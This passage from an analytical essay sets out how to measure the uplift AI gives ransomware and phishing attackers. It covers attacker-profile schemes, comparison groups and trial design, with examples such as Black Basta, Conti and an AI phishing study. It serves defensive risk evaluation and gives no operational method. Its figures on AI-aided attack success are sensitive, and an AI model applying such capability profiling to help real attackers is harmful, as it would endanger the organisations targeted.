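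Their division of uplift into three kinds is more useful than the numbers. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it, so going from 3.1% to 10.1% is an uplift of 3.2. Volume uplift compares the number of attacks with and without AI, where the number of attacks is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes. Target uplift is the ability of the same attackers to take on larger and better-defended victims. If AI lowers the skill barrier, more people should become attackers, whereas if it mainly saves labour, existing attackers should make more attempts. Either change would raise the number of attacks, so researchers who count only attacks can't tell which has happened.

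The networks share some weaknesses with the invented example. In the networks that Murray and colleagues built, a step either succeeds or fails, with nothing in between. The researchers also had no suitable test of social engineering, the deception that ransomware groups rely on to get into companies. Data on failed attacks are rare because attackers seldom publish their failures and victims often hide attacks, so leaked chats are valuable evidence despite their gaps. Jackson and colleagues add that security firms may overstate threats to sell their products, and that a network goes out of date unless someone keeps revising it.

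Even an accurate network would not determine how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' safety frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so a company could calculate a high probability without being required to act on it.

### Whose ability to measure

The chance at each stage also depends on who the attacker is. Zhang proposes that before running a test, testers use a scheme from June 2026 to describe the attacker they have in mind. The scheme has six attributes, each with four or five levels, for a total of 29 levels. One of Zhang's two sample profiles is a criminal group of five people who want quick money.

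| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level | Zhang's sample criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI systems | Types questions into existing products | Goes beyond what experts thought possible | Builds its own workflows around AI models |
| Prior knowledge of the field | None | Intuitive mastery | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 people or more | A few people with an informal leader |
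| Infrastructure | What anyone can get | Large permanent facilities | Its own purpose-built systems |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | A day to a week |

The scale for prior knowledge draws on Dreyfus's stages of skill and Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge, and describes the explicit and tacit knowledge a person has at each of its five levels. Someone at the third level can plan an approach, and someone at the fourth can carry it out and solve problems without help. Black Basta's second office seems to have been stuck below the fourth level when it had to work from an unfamiliar kind of access. A trial that recruited only complete novices or only experts would miss people like these, who may gain the most from AI.

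The profile affects the test's design. Zhang suggests giving participants hints for steps that the imagined attacker could already do, so that they don't fail at something irrelevant. To represent an organised group, several people should divide the work over many sessions. Participants also need time to get used to the test environment, since a real attacker with months to spare would have that time.

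Different testers might still fill in the profile differently. Zhang describes the sample group's infrastructure as rented but places it at the level for systems a group owns and controls. The scheme puts Conti's campaigns at the $1 million to $10 million level, apparently because of a report that the group spent $6 million in a year. Gray and colleagues identified $31.2 million in expenses, which would put Conti at the top level.

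The scheme also omits trust and reputation. A newcomer and a well-known affiliate could have identical profiles, although a ransomware service would accept only the affiliate. For ransomware, testers would also need to record, at a minimum, whether the attacker has partners and whether those partners have reason to be honest.

### Choosing the comparison group

The same result can show a large gain from AI or none, depending on the comparison. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which an automated AI system researched people and wrote emails to them, and 54% clicked on the link. Conventional phishing emails got 12%, and human experts did about as well as the AI system. So AI added 42 percentage points for somebody who could otherwise send only conventional emails, but it only saved time for a group that already had an expert, which was closer to Black Basta's situation.

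A ransomware trial should give the group without AI what a real beginner can get: ordinary administration tools, a good manual and a search engine. Zhang describes a biosecurity trial from March 2026 that partly did this. Novices with several AI models answered about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. But the tasks tested knowledge, so the trial doesn't show how much AI would help with practical work.

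A third group could use an older AI model that anyone can download. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of people succeed with the manual alone, 25% with the manual and the older model, and 30% with the manual and a new model. The new model's developer could correctly report a gain of only five percentage points, but AI as a whole would have added 20. Publishing both figures would avoid the problem that Jackson and colleagues see in comparing each model only with the last.

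Researchers can also see what a person adds by comparing people using AI with AI agents working alone. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) did this at a live capture-the-flag contest, where 41 of the 95 participants took part in the study. If agents alone do as well as agents with a skilled user, the user's skill no longer matters for that kind of task, and trials with beginners would tell researchers little more.

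### What to record

Breaking results down by prior skill can show whether AI replaced skill or labour. Suppose that without AI 5% of beginners and 40% of experienced people complete a task. If the figures with AI are 35% and 45%, AI has mostly supplied the skill that beginners lacked. If they are 10% and 80%, AI has doubled both groups' success rates, and experienced people are still eight times as likely to succeed. The overall success rate would rise in either case, so it can't show the difference on its own.

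Recovering from errors is a good test of practised judgement, because a manual mostly describes what happens when things go well. Testers could put a harmless fault into the exercise, such as a wrong page in the instructions, and record whether the participant notices it, whether the participant or the AI system noticed it first, and how long the repair takes. They should score noticing and repairing separately. JadePuffer's agent repaired its code quickly, but neither it nor its operator seems to have noticed the missing keys.

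Testers can also measure how much expert help people need. Participants could call an expert when they get stuck, and the testers would log each request and answer, then count how often people only needed a fact and how often the expert had to take over. If beginners need the expert to take over ten times without AI but only twice with it, AI has helped them even if they don't finish the task.

As an easier substitute, Rodriguez and colleagues suggest judging the expertise required from the complexity of the instructions people give the AI system. This could mislead, since an expert who knows exactly what to ask for may need only one short instruction. The log of requests for help is more direct, although it takes up experts' time.

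The number of participants may be the biggest obstacle. A trial needs about 60 people in each group to detect even a large effect, so testing four levels of prior skill, each with and without AI, would take about 480 people. Researchers could reduce that number by having each person do several similar tasks, some with AI and some without, in random order. But people learn from each task, so those who start with AI may do better later without it.
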